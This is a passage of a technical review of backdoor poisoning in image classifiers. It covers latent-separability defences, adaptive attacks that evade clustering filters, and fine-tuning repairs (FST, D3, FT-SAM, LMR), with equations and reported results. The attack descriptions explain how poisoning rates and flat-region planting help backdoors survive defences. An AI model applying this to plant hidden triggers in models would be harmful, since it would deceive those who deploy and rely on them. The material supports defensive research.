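where *σ*<sub>i</sub> sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose points lie at distance 1 from their own group and 2 from the other, which gives a silhouette score of 0.5. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes these distances to about 10.05 and 10.20, and the score falls to about 0.015. The t-SNE plot can stay exactly the same.

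Bergam and colleagues proved more generally that any plot with perfect clusters could also come from data with arbitrarily weak ones. They also proved that the plot cannot place one point extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. A plot in which poisoned and clean examples mix therefore doesn't prove that they lie close together in feature space. The silhouette scores and the linear classifier are better evidence for the effect of the adaptive attacks, because they use the original feature space.

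### Looking at other layers and at the images themselves

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that the separation between triggered and clean inputs appears in different hidden layers for different attacks. They paid particular attention to attacks without a single target class, such as those that send each class to the next one. For each training example, their method takes an unusually large or small value from every feature map in every layer and combines these values into one description. It then divides the whole dataset into two clusters and treats the one that stays together over a wider range of densities as poisoned. They report that the method works against 22 attacks and resists attacks adapted to evade it. The dependence on the layer agrees with the steering tests on vision transformers in the previous section.

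Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024), in *LFPD*, create the separation during training instead of searching for it. They find corners in each image and count how many match between two images, which gives a similarity *s*<sub>ij</sub>. Pairs below a threshold get a similarity of zero. The training loss is

Σ<sub>i</sub> *L*(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>) + *β* Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *s*<sub>ij</sub> ‖*φ*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *φ*(*x*<sub>j</sub>)‖,

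where *L* is the usual classification loss and *β* sets the strength of the added term. Images that share a trigger tend to match, so the added term pulls their features together. In an adaptive attack, some of those images carry correct labels, and they help to pull the mislabelled ones away from the target class. The attacker's own disguise therefore works in the defender's favour.

On CIFAR-10, this method found nearly all the poisoned images from both of Qi and colleagues' attacks and from an earlier attack called TaCT, with at most 0.3% false alarms. Beatrix, a defence that examines correlations between features, found almost none. After unlearning the flagged images, the model had an ASR of 0.1% for TaCT, 4.8% for adaptive Blend and 6.3% for the adaptive patch. However, Guo and colleagues chose each method's detection threshold using the true labels, which a real defender doesn't have.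 The matching might also miss a trigger that leaves no repeated corners, such as a smooth warp.

In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) still assume that backdoored models differ from clean ones in latent separability, but they object to measuring it through clusters or distances. Khaddaj and colleagues list separability among the assumptions an informed attacker can violate.

### The sparse band between two classes

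The adaptive attacks hide poisoned examples among clean members of the target class. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, place them in the gap between classes. If *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average features of two classes, their "ambiguous boundary band" is the set of feature vectors *z* for which

|(*z* − (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)/2)·(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)| ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* now sets the width of the band. This is a flat slab around the plane halfway between the two averages.

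Feng and colleagues describe the band as a region with few training examples, but their formula does not measure density. With averages (1, 0) and (0, 1), the condition becomes |*z*₁ − *z*₂| ≤ *ε*. Both (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 5) satisfy it, although (5, 5) is far from both classes. The band can also differ from the real decision boundary, because the band depends on the class averages and the boundary depends on the weights of the head.

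In their main proposition, an attacker relabels *k* examples in the band as the target class. The share of the band that the model assigns to other classes then shrinks exponentially with *k*, while clean accuracy falls at most in proportion to the change in the weights. The proof starts from a margin of at least −*ε* for the target class. If each relabelled example raises that margin by *m* on average, then *k* of them raise it by at least *km*/2 with high probability, and the prediction flips once *km*/2 exceeds *ε*. The bound on lost accuracy relies on the assumption that few clean inputs lie close enough to a boundary for a small change to affect them.

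Real networks do not meet several of the proof's conditions. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. It also treats the relabelled examples as independent influences on the weights, although they share a trigger and the model learns from them together. Much of the argument depends on a further assumption that each example pushes the margin in the right direction on average. The bound on clean accuracy accounts for changes in the head but not in the features, although the victim trains the whole network.

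Even if all the conditions held, the proof would not show that a few examples are enough. Its bound on each example's influence is inversely proportional to the size of the training set, so crossing a band of fixed width takes more examples as the training set grows. The proposition is better read as a motivation for the attack than as an explanation of its success.

The experiments are more persuasive. Feng and colleagues optimised a faint pattern to draw the features of images from all classes together, and poisoned 0.01% of the training set, which is five images for CIFAR-10. In a ResNet-18, ASR reached 99.4% and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, convolutional networks lost 2.2 to 7.6 points of clean accuracy, far more than expected from the theory for so few images. The high ASR may also be due as much to the trigger as to any shift in the boundary, because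 the pattern is optimised to move features.

Three defences that change the model or its training left ASR above 85%: NAD, FT-SAM (a form of fine-tuning), and Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates suspicious examples during training and unlearns them. Two detectors, Beatrix and IBD-PSC, typically caught fewer than 10% of triggered inputs. A third, Scale-up, caught more, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its aggressive design.

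This attack makes triggered inputs more compact, so they could form a distinct cluster and still be hard to find in the training data. Five poisoned images are 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 class, and at that share the spectral signatures guarantee would require a gap of about 77*σ*.

### What a defender can assume

We can reasonably expect triggered and clean inputs to separate under an ordinary attack with a few hundred poisoned images, but the poisoning rate affects how easily a defender can find the separation. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images from 150 to 300, the share that activation clustering removed rose from zero to 85.3% for Blend and from 30.6% to 95.7% for the input-aware attack. A low rate alone does not hide an attack, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisoned images when Blend used only 50.

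Suppressing the separation limits how strong the attack can be. With 50 mislabelled images, adaptive Blend reached an ASR of only 18.1%, and with about 1,000, the filters began to detect it again. Adding more correctly labelled triggered images hid the attack better but weakened it. With 150 mislabelled and 450 correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed none of the mislabelled ones, but ASR fell to 56.5%.

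The defender also has to choose a layer, and the last hidden layer is not always the right one. A defender with only a finished model and a clean defence set cannot check any of this directly, because the silhouette score and other measures of separation need triggered examples. They can tentatively assume separation if the attacker is careless, but should not rely on it if the attacker knows the defence.

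## Why does ordinary fine-tuning often leave the backdoor in place?

Plain fine-tuning is the simplest repair and needs no assumption about where triggered inputs lie in feature space. The defender continues training the whole model on the defence set with the ordinary classification loss, hoping that the backdoor fades because no training example uses it any more. This often leaves the backdoor nearly intact, because clean examples do little to change the weights that respond to the trigger. Several later methods keep the clean examples and add a loss term or a training step that changes those weights.

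### What clean examples can change

Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For one example with features *h*, its gradient for the head weights of class *c* is

(*p*<sub>c</sub> − *y*<sub>c</sub>) *h*,

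where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the model's probability for class *c*, and *y*<sub>c</sub> is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The factor in brackets is close to zero when the model already classifies the example confidently. A backdoored model usually classifies clean inputs confidently, so those inputs produce only small gradients. The gradient is also a multiple of *h*, so a head weight doesn't change at all if its feature is zero on every clean input.

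In the two-feature example from the first section, the clean input has features (1, 0), and the model gives the target class T a probability of 1.8%. The gradient for T's weights, which are (−2, 5), is therefore (0.018, 0). Training lowers the −2 slightly but doesn't change the 5, which the trigger depends on. The attack eventually fails because the first feature counts more and more towards class A, but this takes about 4,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

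Fine-tuning on clean members of T can make the problem worse. The model gives the member at (0.5, 0.5) a probability of only 62% for T, so training on it raises both of T's weights, including the weight of 5 that the trigger exploits. This happens because the genuine member and the triggered input share a feature.

In a real network, fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers. Clean and triggered inputs both pass through those layers, so the trigger shift may change as a side effect. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that this effect was small. They fine-tuned a PreAct-ResNet18 (a variant of ResNet-18) with a Blend backdoor for 100 passes through 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training data. ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. In the last convolutional layer, the neurons' weight norms (the lengths of their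 weight vectors) barely changed. The gradients were tiny for all 512 neurons and no larger for the ones that responded most to the trigger.

### Why a lower poisoning rate can make repair harder

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested plain fine-tuning and head-only tuning, which freezes the earlier layers and trains just the head. They used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. At rates of 10% and above, head-only tuning brought the attack success rate below 5% for BadNets, Blend and SSBA, while lowering clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. It did the same for the clean-label attack at a 5% poisoning rate. Both methods failed at lower rates, so an attacker can make a backdoor harder to remove by poisoning fewer images.

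Min and colleagues then tried two variations that replace the old head with a randomly initialized one. The first trains the whole model. The second freezes the new head and trains only the earlier layers, so the features have to change to fit it. The table gives ASR in percent at 1% poisoning, followed by averages over the 1% and 0.5% poisoning rates.

| | No defence | Head only | Whole model | New head, whole model | New frozen head, features only |
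|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 16.7 | 3.2 |
| Blend | 98.1 | 99.0 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 8.5 |
| SSBA | 79.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 21.0 | 5.6 |
| Clean-label | 99.2 | 100 | 94.8 | 89.9 | 65.0 |
| Average ASR, both rates | 89.9 | 90.9 | 74.4 | 52.6 | 15.1 |
| Average clean accuracy, both rates | 94.7 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 91.8 |

Freezing the new head made a large difference. A trainable head can adapt to the old features, so the earlier layers need not change much. With a frozen random head, the model can classify clean images correctly only if the earlier layers change each class's features to fit the new weights, which are unrelated to the old ones. The trigger shifts features in a way that suited the old head, and fine-tuning includes no triggered examples to adapt that shift to the new head. The method lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points. It is also unreliable against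 the clean-label attack, where ASR was 65.0% at 1% poisoning and 22.2% at 0.5%.

Min and colleagues attribute the effect of the poisoning rate to entangled features. In their account, a model trained on many triggered images places them in their own region of feature space, away from genuine members of the target class, but a model trained on few mixes the two groups. At 10% poisoning, CIFAR-10 contains about one triggered image labelled as the target class for every genuine member, and at 1% about one for every ten. If the groups mix, no head can keep the genuine members in the target class and send the triggered inputs elsewhere, which would explain why head-only tuning fails at low poisoning rates.

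Their direct evidence is a set of t-SNE plots of a Blend model, but such plots can show overlap where the feature space has none. Qi and colleagues' tests of latent separability provide better support. In those tests, doubling the number of poisoned images made them much easier to find with activation clustering. The table also fits the account, because the method that changes the features most has the lowest ASR.

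Entanglement doesn't explain why head-only tuning succeeds at high poisoning rates. When clean and backdoor features are separate, the head can assign triggered inputs to a class other than the attacker's target, but clean examples don't directly train it to do so. Min and colleagues used large learning rates for the head, from 0.3 to 0.7, which may help explain the success because they let the head's weights move far from their old values.

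A high poisoning rate doesn't guarantee that plain fine-tuning will work, either. Min and colleagues found it effective at a 10% rate, but at the same rate it left Blend's ASR at 82.22% in Zhu and colleagues' test and at 96.11% in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2025). For the input-aware attack, it left an ASR of 65.85% in Zhu and colleagues' test but 1.72% in Wei and colleagues', although both used the same network and took their attack settings from *BackdoorBench*. One good result for plain fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another model, even one with the same kind of backdoor.

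### Feature Shift Tuning

Min and colleagues designed Feature Shift Tuning (FST) to change the features as much as a frozen random head does, with less damage to clean accuracy. It gives the model a new random head and trains all the weights to minimise

(cross-entropy on the defence set) + *α*⟨*w*, *w*<sub>orig</sub>⟩, with ‖*w*‖ = ‖*w*<sub>orig</sub>‖.

Here *w* contains all the new head's weights, *w*<sub>orig</sub> contains those of the backdoored head, and *α* sets the strength of the added term. The inner product ⟨*w*, *w*<sub>orig</sub>⟩ multiplies the two entry by entry and sums the results. It is large when the heads are similar, so minimising it moves the new head away from the backdoored one.

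The cross-entropy loss keeps the model accurate on clean images. It also changes the features, which the added term can't do directly because it depends only on the head's weights. As the head moves away from its old weights, the earlier layers have to produce different features to keep the classification correct.

The added term also changes weights that clean examples don't affect, because its gradient is *αw*<sub>orig</sub> for every input. In the two-feature example, it adds *α*(−2, 5) to the gradient for T's weights, so every step lowers the weight on the second feature, even though the clean input of class A has no effect on that weight. The term acts equally against weights that clean inputs need, but there the cross-entropy opposes it. The two terms conflict when genuine members of T rely on the second feature, but the earlier layers can resolve this conflict by giving those members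 another feature.

The head's norm has to be fixed because the objective otherwise has no minimum. Suppose a head classifies the defence set correctly and has a negative inner product with the original head. Doubling all its weights and biases doubles both the inner product and every margin, and the larger margins lower the cross-entropy. Training could therefore lower the total without limit by making the weights larger, and the inner product would come to dominate. Min and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the head to the original's norm after every step.

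With both norms equal, the squared distance between the heads is

‖*w* − *w*<sub>orig</sub>‖² = 2‖*w*<sub>orig</sub>‖² − 2⟨*w*, *w*<sub>orig</sub>⟩,

so a smaller inner product means a greater distance.

On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 2% of the training data as the defence set and fine-tuned for ten passes. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with poisoning rates of at most 5%, average ASR fell from 87.81% to 0.52%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. The highest remaining ASR was 3.07%, for Blend at 5% poisoning. The ASR of Qi and colleagues' adaptive Blend attack fell from 83.03% to 1.37%. Results were similar on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, where average ASR fell to 0.41%.

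The method also kept overall ASR below 2% with a defence set of only 50 images, or 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Min and colleagues attribute this to the fixed norm, which limits the heads that training can reach.

In a VGG19 network, whose classifier has more than one linear layer, FST failed when applied only to the last one but worked much better when applied to the whole classifier. Presumably, the old mapping from trigger to target class can survive in a layer that the added term doesn't apply to.

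Larger pre-trained models lost more accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, FST cut the average ASR of a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, to 0.19%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.22% to 79.67%. The new head seems to have caused most of the drop in ASR. Min and colleagues had reduced *α* to 0.001, and training the whole model with a new head but no added term gave nearly the same result, with an ASR of 1.90% and a clean accuracy of 80.38%.

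### Moving the weights as far as possible

Wei and colleagues approached the same failure through the weights of the whole model. They planted four backdoors (BadNets, WaNet, input-aware and SSBA) and fine-tuned each model on all the available clean data, so that a shortage of data couldn't explain the outcome. They then evaluated models on the straight line

*θ*<sub>t</sub> = *θ*<sub>init</sub> + *t*(*θ*<sub>ft</sub> − *θ*<sub>init</sub>),

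where *θ*<sub>init</sub> stands for the backdoored weights and *θ*<sub>ft</sub> for the fine-tuned ones. At *t* = 0 the model is the backdoored one, at *t* = 1 it is the fine-tuned one, and at *t* = 2 it has moved twice as far in the same direction.

At each point, they measured the loss on clean inputs and the "backdoor loss", which is low when the model assigns triggered inputs to the target class. From *t* = 0 to *t* = 1, the clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. From *t* = 1 to *t* = 2, the backdoor loss rose substantially and ASR fell, while the clean loss hardly changed. In these models, plain fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough to remove the backdoor.

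A local approximation gives some intuition for this. If the backdoored weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, the loss near them rises by roughly

(*t*²/2) Δ<sup>T</sup>*H*Δ,

where Δ = *θ*<sub>ft</sub> − *θ*<sub>init</sub> and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Going twice as far makes the rise four times as large. Wei and colleagues present this as a conceptual aid and not as a proof. It also requires some curvature along Δ. If the backdoor loss is flat in that direction, going further achieves nothing.

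Their method, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), therefore looks for the weights that are furthest from the backdoored ones while the clean loss stays below a limit *ε*. In practice, it minimises

−*d*(*θ*<sub>s</sub>, *θ*<sub>init,s</sub>) + *λ* max(0, *L*<sub>clean</sub> − *ε*),

where *d* is the distance, *θ*<sub>s</sub> is a chosen part of the weights, and *λ* sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. While the clean loss is below *ε*, the penalty is zero and only the distance counts. Wei and colleagues measure the distance only on the linear layers, because a model that moves far from all its old weights can overfit a small defence set. They also constrain the norm of these layers. Otherwise the method could gain distance by enlarging all the weights of the head, which has little effect on which class wins.

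In a ResNet, the only linear layer is the head. With the head's norm fixed at its original value, D3's maximising of the distance from the old weights is equivalent to FST's minimising of the inner product, by the identity above. The methods differ in that FST starts from a random head and always minimises the clean loss, whereas D3 accepts any clean loss below the limit.

Moving the weights far from their original values doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. Suppose the neurons that produce a model's features are reordered, and the weights before and after them are reordered to match. The new weights might be far from the old ones and have the same norm, but the model would give exactly the same output for every input, with or without the trigger. Fine-tuning is unlikely to arrive at such a copy, but the example shows that these methods depend on the path that training takes as well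 as on their objectives.

Wei and colleagues tested D3 on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks at 10% poisoning, using a 5% defence set. Average ASR fell from 96.91% to 0.46% with D3, and to 38.86% with plain fine-tuning. D3 also kept ASR below 1.3% for the three attacks tested at 1% poisoning. In the 10% tests, D3 raised average clean accuracy by 0.89 points, but nearly all of this came from SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern to images. At that poisoning rate, SIG alters as many images as the whole target class contains, and clean accuracy before the defence is only 84.48%. Without SIG, the average gain was 0.13 points.

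The defence needs the right balance between distance and clean loss. Raising *λ* from 10, the value used in the main tests, to 40 gives the clean loss more weight, and this increased Blend's attack success rate from 0.22% to 23.36%. Using a smaller defence set mainly reduced clean accuracy. After removing the BadNets backdoor, clean accuracy was 90.77% with 5% of the training data and 88.57% with 1%.

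### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

FT-SAM, the method of Zhu and colleagues, keeps the original head and changes how each training step works. It rests on an observation about neurons in the last convolutional layer. In models with ten different backdoors, the neurons whose activations changed most when the trigger was present also tended to have large weight norms. FT-SAM tries to disturb those neurons more than the others by solving

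min<sub>w</sub> max<sub>δ</sub> *L*(*w* + *δ*), with ‖*T*<sup>−1</sup>*δ*‖ ≤ *ρ*.

Here *w* stands for all the model's weights, *L* is the loss on clean examples, *δ* is a temporary change to the weights, and *T* is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Each training step finds the small *δ* that raises *L* most, then updates *w* using the gradient at *w* + *δ*. This favours "flat" solutions, where small changes in the weights raise the loss only slightly.

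To a first approximation, the worst change to weight *i* is proportional to *w*<sub>i</sub>²*g*<sub>i</sub>, where *g*<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of the clean loss for that weight. For the same gradient, a weight twice as large changes four times as much. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning with these changes produced much larger gradients than plain fine-tuning, especially for the neurons that responded most to the trigger. The norms of those neurons also shrank the most.

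FT-SAM still uses only clean examples. In the two-feature example, the clean input of class A gives a gradient of exactly zero for the weight of 5, so the temporary change and the update are also zero. FT-SAM can amplify a weak effect of clean inputs on the backdoor's weights but, unlike the added term in FST, can't create one. It probably works because clean images activate most neurons in a real network at least slightly.

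On CIFAR-10, with ten attacks at 10% poisoning and a 5% defence set, FT-SAM cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 95.71% to 2.47%, while plain fine-tuning cut it to 38.81%. Clean accuracy was about the same for both, at 92.10% and 91.83%. On Tiny-ImageNet, FT-SAM cut ASR to 1.16% but lowered clean accuracy from 56.35% to 52.18%.

### How the methods compare

Each method did best in the paper that introduced it, but rankings differ across later tests. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) compared FT-SAM and FST with their own method in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, using six attacks at 10% poisoning. The table gives average ASR in percent after each defence. A dash means the test didn't include that method.

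| Test | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | FST | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: CIFAR-10, 10% poisoning | 38.8 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Min and colleagues: CIFAR-10, 0.3% to 5% poisoning | – | 22.1 (simplified version) | 0.5 | – |
| Wei and colleagues: CIFAR-10, 10% poisoning | 38.9 | 3.9 | – | 0.5 |
| Iwahana and colleagues: CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | – | 2.0 | 39.9 | – |
| Iwahana and colleagues: CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | – | 6.5 | 21.5 | – |
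| Iwahana and colleagues: GTSRB, ResNet-18 | – | 34.1 | 35.5 | – |

Min and colleagues' comparison is not quite fair to FT-SAM. The original code was not yet public, so they wrote a simplified version and chose a different setting for *ρ*. Their attacks also used lower poisoning rates, at which FT-SAM may be weaker.

The reversal in Iwahana and colleagues' results is harder to explain. FST left the ASR of the BadNets patch at 100% on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with a ResNet-18, although this is one of the easiest attacks to remove. Min and colleagues had used FST to reduce that ASR to zero at 5% poisoning, and reported that it also removed backdoors easily at 10% to 30%. The more recent results in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) are closer to theirs. FST reduced the ASR of every earlier attack in that comparison to single digits, though the new attack kept an ASR between 31% and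 100%. Different settings could explain the disagreement, but the cause is unclear.

Wei and colleagues also compared the methods against an attacker who prepares for fine-tuning. This attacker uses sharpness-aware training to plant the backdoor in a flat region, where the backdoor loss rises slowly as the weights move. By the approximation above, a defence then has to move the weights further. At the strongest setting, the results were:

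| ASR after defence (%) | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | FST | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets in a flat region | 71.2 | 54.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Blend in a flat region | 82.2 | 91.9 | 12.6 | 2.7 |

FT-SAM did worse than plain fine-tuning against Blend, perhaps because the attacker had already provided the kind of flat solution FT-SAM favours. The two methods that move the head away from its old weights did much better. This is the clearest evidence for moving the weights deliberately, although it comes from D3's designers and covers only two attacks on one small network.

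*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also found that distance from the backdoored weights matters. Repaired models lay in a different low-loss region from the backdoored model, separated by a barrier of higher error. Even so, a backdoor can return after a repair that looks successful.

On present evidence, a defender has reason to try FST or D3 before plain fine-tuning, but not to trust any of these methods without testing. Most of the results come from small images, as is common in the field. The survey by Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defence papers test on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. Average clean accuracy can also hide damage to a single class, as it did for D3 in Song and colleagues' test.

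The main comparisons also leave out recovered accuracy, and none of the three objectives directly trains the model to classify triggered inputs correctly. FST and D3 move the head away from its old weights, and FT-SAM perturbs large weights, but only clean examples determine where the new boundaries lie.

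## Can the target class be pushed back using clean data alone?

FST, D3 and FT-SAM all change a model without identifying the attacker's target class. A defender who knew the target class could move its boundary away from the clean inputs of every other class. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to do this with a small set of clean images. Their method, LMR, estimates the target class, trains the model to score it well below competing classes, and then restores accuracy on images that really belong to it.

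### Finding the target class by unlearning

LMR begins with a step that Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. The defender trains a copy of the model to raise its cross-entropy on clean images, and stops when accuracy is close to random guessing. Li and colleagues found that the resulting model tends to assign every clean image to the backdoor's target class. Their explanation is that this "unlearning" mainly erases the clean features the model has learned and leaves the backdoor neurons largely intact.

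LMR gives each class *k* the score

*s*(*k*) = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>k</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>),

where *p*<sub>k</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the unlearned model's probability of class *k* for the *i*-th of *m* clean images. The class with the highest score, *c*, is the estimated target. The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* reports a correct estimate in every test, covering eleven attacks and five combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10 and a 12-class subset of ImageNet, each class served in turn as the target.

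However, some class always has the highest score, so this step selects a target even when the model has no backdoor. The reported tests used only backdoored models, so they don't show how much harm LMR does when it pushes back a class that no backdoor targets.

### Pushing the class back

Phase 1 trains the network on a sum of three losses. Let *z*<sub>k</sub> be the logit of class *k* and *y* the correct class of a clean image.

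- Selective cross-entropy is the ordinary classification loss, but it skips images labelled *c*. Those images would train the model to raise the logit that the defence is trying to lower.
- The suppression loss applies to images outside class *c* and equals max(0, *z*<sub>c</sub> − max<sub>j≠c</sub> *z*<sub>j</sub> + *m*₁), with *m*₁ = 3. It reaches zero when the margin of the target class is −3 or lower.
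- The conditional margin loss is max(0, max<sub>j≠y</sub> *z*<sub>j</sub> − *z*<sub>y</sub> + *m*₂), with *m*₂ = 0.5. It penalises the model unless the correct class leads by at least 0.5.

The total is

*L*<sub>selective</sub> + *α* *L*<sub>suppression</sub> + *β* *L*<sub>conditional</sub>, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

The suppression loss treats the correct class like any other competitor of *c*, so a triggered input can still end up in a wrong third class, as one did in the two-feature example. The other two losses keep clean images in their correct classes, but they can't do the same for triggered images because the defender doesn't have any.

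Phase 1 ends when accuracy on class *c* approaches random guessing, or after a fixed number of passes. By then the model may hardly recognise the target class, which would lower ASR by itself. Getting the model to recognise the class again without restoring the backdoor is harder.

### Pruning the head and restoring accuracy

Phase 2 starts by removing some of the features that feed the head. Each column of the head's weight matrix *W* holds one feature's weights for all the classes. LMR scores column *j* by how much its weight for the target class changed during Phase 1:

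*s*<sub>j</sub> = |*W*<sub>c,j</sub>(after) − *W*<sub>c,j</sub>(before)|.

It sets the highest-scoring columns to zero and freezes them, so the corresponding features no longer affect any class. It then trains the rest of the model with ordinary cross-entropy on all the clean images, including those of class *c*. Yang and colleagues intend the pruning to remove the shortcut from backdoor features to the target class before this training can rebuild it.

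Pruning the columns that changed most works only if the trigger uses those columns. In the two-feature example, training on the clean input of class A changes only the weights on the first feature. LMR would prune that feature, which the model needs to recognise A, and keep the weight of 5 that the trigger uses. The example exaggerates the risk for a real network, but the published ablation compares only the losses and doesn't test the pruning separately.

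### Why a larger margin should stop the trigger

Yang and colleagues support Phase 1 with a short derivation. For a clean image outside class *c*, let *b* be the strongest competitor of *c*. Let *v* be the shift the trigger causes in the features that enter the head.

After the trigger, the best competitor of *c* scores at least as high as *b* does. The new margin of *c* is therefore at most *z*<sub>c</sub> − *z*<sub>b</sub>, measured on the triggered image. On the clean image, the margin was exactly *z*<sub>c</sub> − *z*<sub>b</sub>. Subtracting the two cancels the constants in the head and gives

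rise in the margin ≤ (*w*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>b</sub>)·*v* ≤ ‖*w*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>b</sub>‖ ‖*v*‖.

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. If the clean margin of *c* is below zero by more than this bound, the trigger can't move the image into class *c*.

In the two-feature example, *w*<sub>T</sub> − *w*<sub>A</sub> = (−4, 5) and *v* = (0, 1). The trigger raises the margin by 5, from −4 to +1, and the bound is √41 × 1, or about 6.4. A clean margin below −6.4 would be safe if the weights and the shift stayed the same. The bound is larger than the actual rise because the shift doesn't point exactly along the weight difference.

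### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound depends on *v*, so a defender can't calculate it without the trigger. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and chose *m*₁ = 3 because it worked in their experiments. Training enforces the margin only on the defence set, but the guarantee requires it on every input the model will receive.

The bound also changes as the model trains. Suppose LMR lowers the clean margin in the two-feature example to −*a* by changing only the weights on the first feature. The weight difference becomes (−*a*, 5), and the bound becomes √(*a*² + 25). The attack fails once *a* exceeds 5, but the guarantee never applies because the bound is always larger than *a*.

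Larger weights don't help either. Doubling every weight in the head doubles the clean margin from −4 to −8, but it also doubles the bound from 6.4 to 12.8 and the triggered margin from +1 to +2. LMR doesn't fix the norm of the head to prevent this scaling, as FST and D3 do.

If the head has no constant terms, the clean margin is (*w*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>b</sub>)·*h*, where *h* is the clean feature vector. This margin is at most ‖*w*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>b</sub>‖ ‖*h*‖, so it can exceed the bound only if ‖*v*‖ is smaller than ‖*h*‖. The guarantee therefore requires the trigger to move the features by less than their own length, whatever value the defender chooses for *m*₁.

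The supplement's measurements also suggest that the margin of 3 is not what stops the attack. Before the defence, clean CIFAR-10 images outside the target class typically had margins of about −6 to −8 for that class. Most already met the requirement, yet adding the trigger still moved them across the boundary.

Phase 1 changed the trigger's effect. Yang and colleagues used the real trigger to plot the rise in the margin against the bound. In the backdoored model the two were almost equal, so the trigger was moving features nearly straight along *w*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>b</sub>. After Phase 1, the shift was shorter and less closely aligned with that direction. They also estimated the fraction of the shift needed to bring each image to the boundary (4/5 in the two-feature example). For most images, this fraction was below 1 before the defence and above 1 after Phase 1, and it stayed above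 1 through Phase 2.

These measurements are good evidence that LMR weakens the backdoor inside the network as well as moving the decision boundary. But the derivation takes the shift as given, so it can't explain why training on clean images shortens it. One possible reason is that the suppression loss acts mainly on the clean images closest to the target class, and these share some features with triggered images.

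### Results on ordinary backdoors

Yang and colleagues tested LMR on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, 10% poisoning and a 1% defence set. The table shows the ASR, in percent, after LMR and after two pruning methods. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), from Li and colleagues, unlearns the clean data, relearns it by rescaling whole filters, and prunes the filters whose scale falls close to zero. MNP selects neurons to prune by the size of their weights. DFST is an attack whose trigger changes the style of the image.

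| Attack | No defence | RNP | MNP | LMR | Clean accuracy before → after LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.00 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 96.36 → 95.85 |
| Blend | 100.00 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 96.57 → 95.59 |
| WaNet | 96.91 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 93.10 → 95.50 |
| Input-aware | 93.76 | 11.64 | 4.23 | 1.12 | 96.56 → 94.60 |
| DFST | 100.00 | 99.86 | 20.24 | 0.70 | 96.56 → 94.57 |
| Average of nine attacks | 96.80 | 13.56 | 3.42 | 0.53 | 95.55 → 95.03 |

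Most of LMR's advantage over RNP comes from the DFST attack. Li and colleagues had used RNP to reduce DFST's ASR to 4.61%, but Yang and colleagues planted the backdoor in deeper features, which they say made RNP much less effective. On the ImageNet subset, LMR reduced average ASR from 94.18% to 0.68%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.50% to 82.26%.

For the ablation, Yang and colleagues chose a low learning rate and little data so that plain fine-tuning would fail. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for a BadNets model on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet images.

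| Losses | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.92 | 99.82 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 92.70 | 93.09 |
| Selective + suppression, *m*₁ = 1 | 69.57 | 83.82 |
| Selective + suppression, *m*₁ = 2 | 42.77 | 21.36 |
| Selective + suppression, *m*₁ = 5 | 35.97 | 2.91 |
| Selective + suppression, *m*₁ = 10 | 4.84 | 3.36 |
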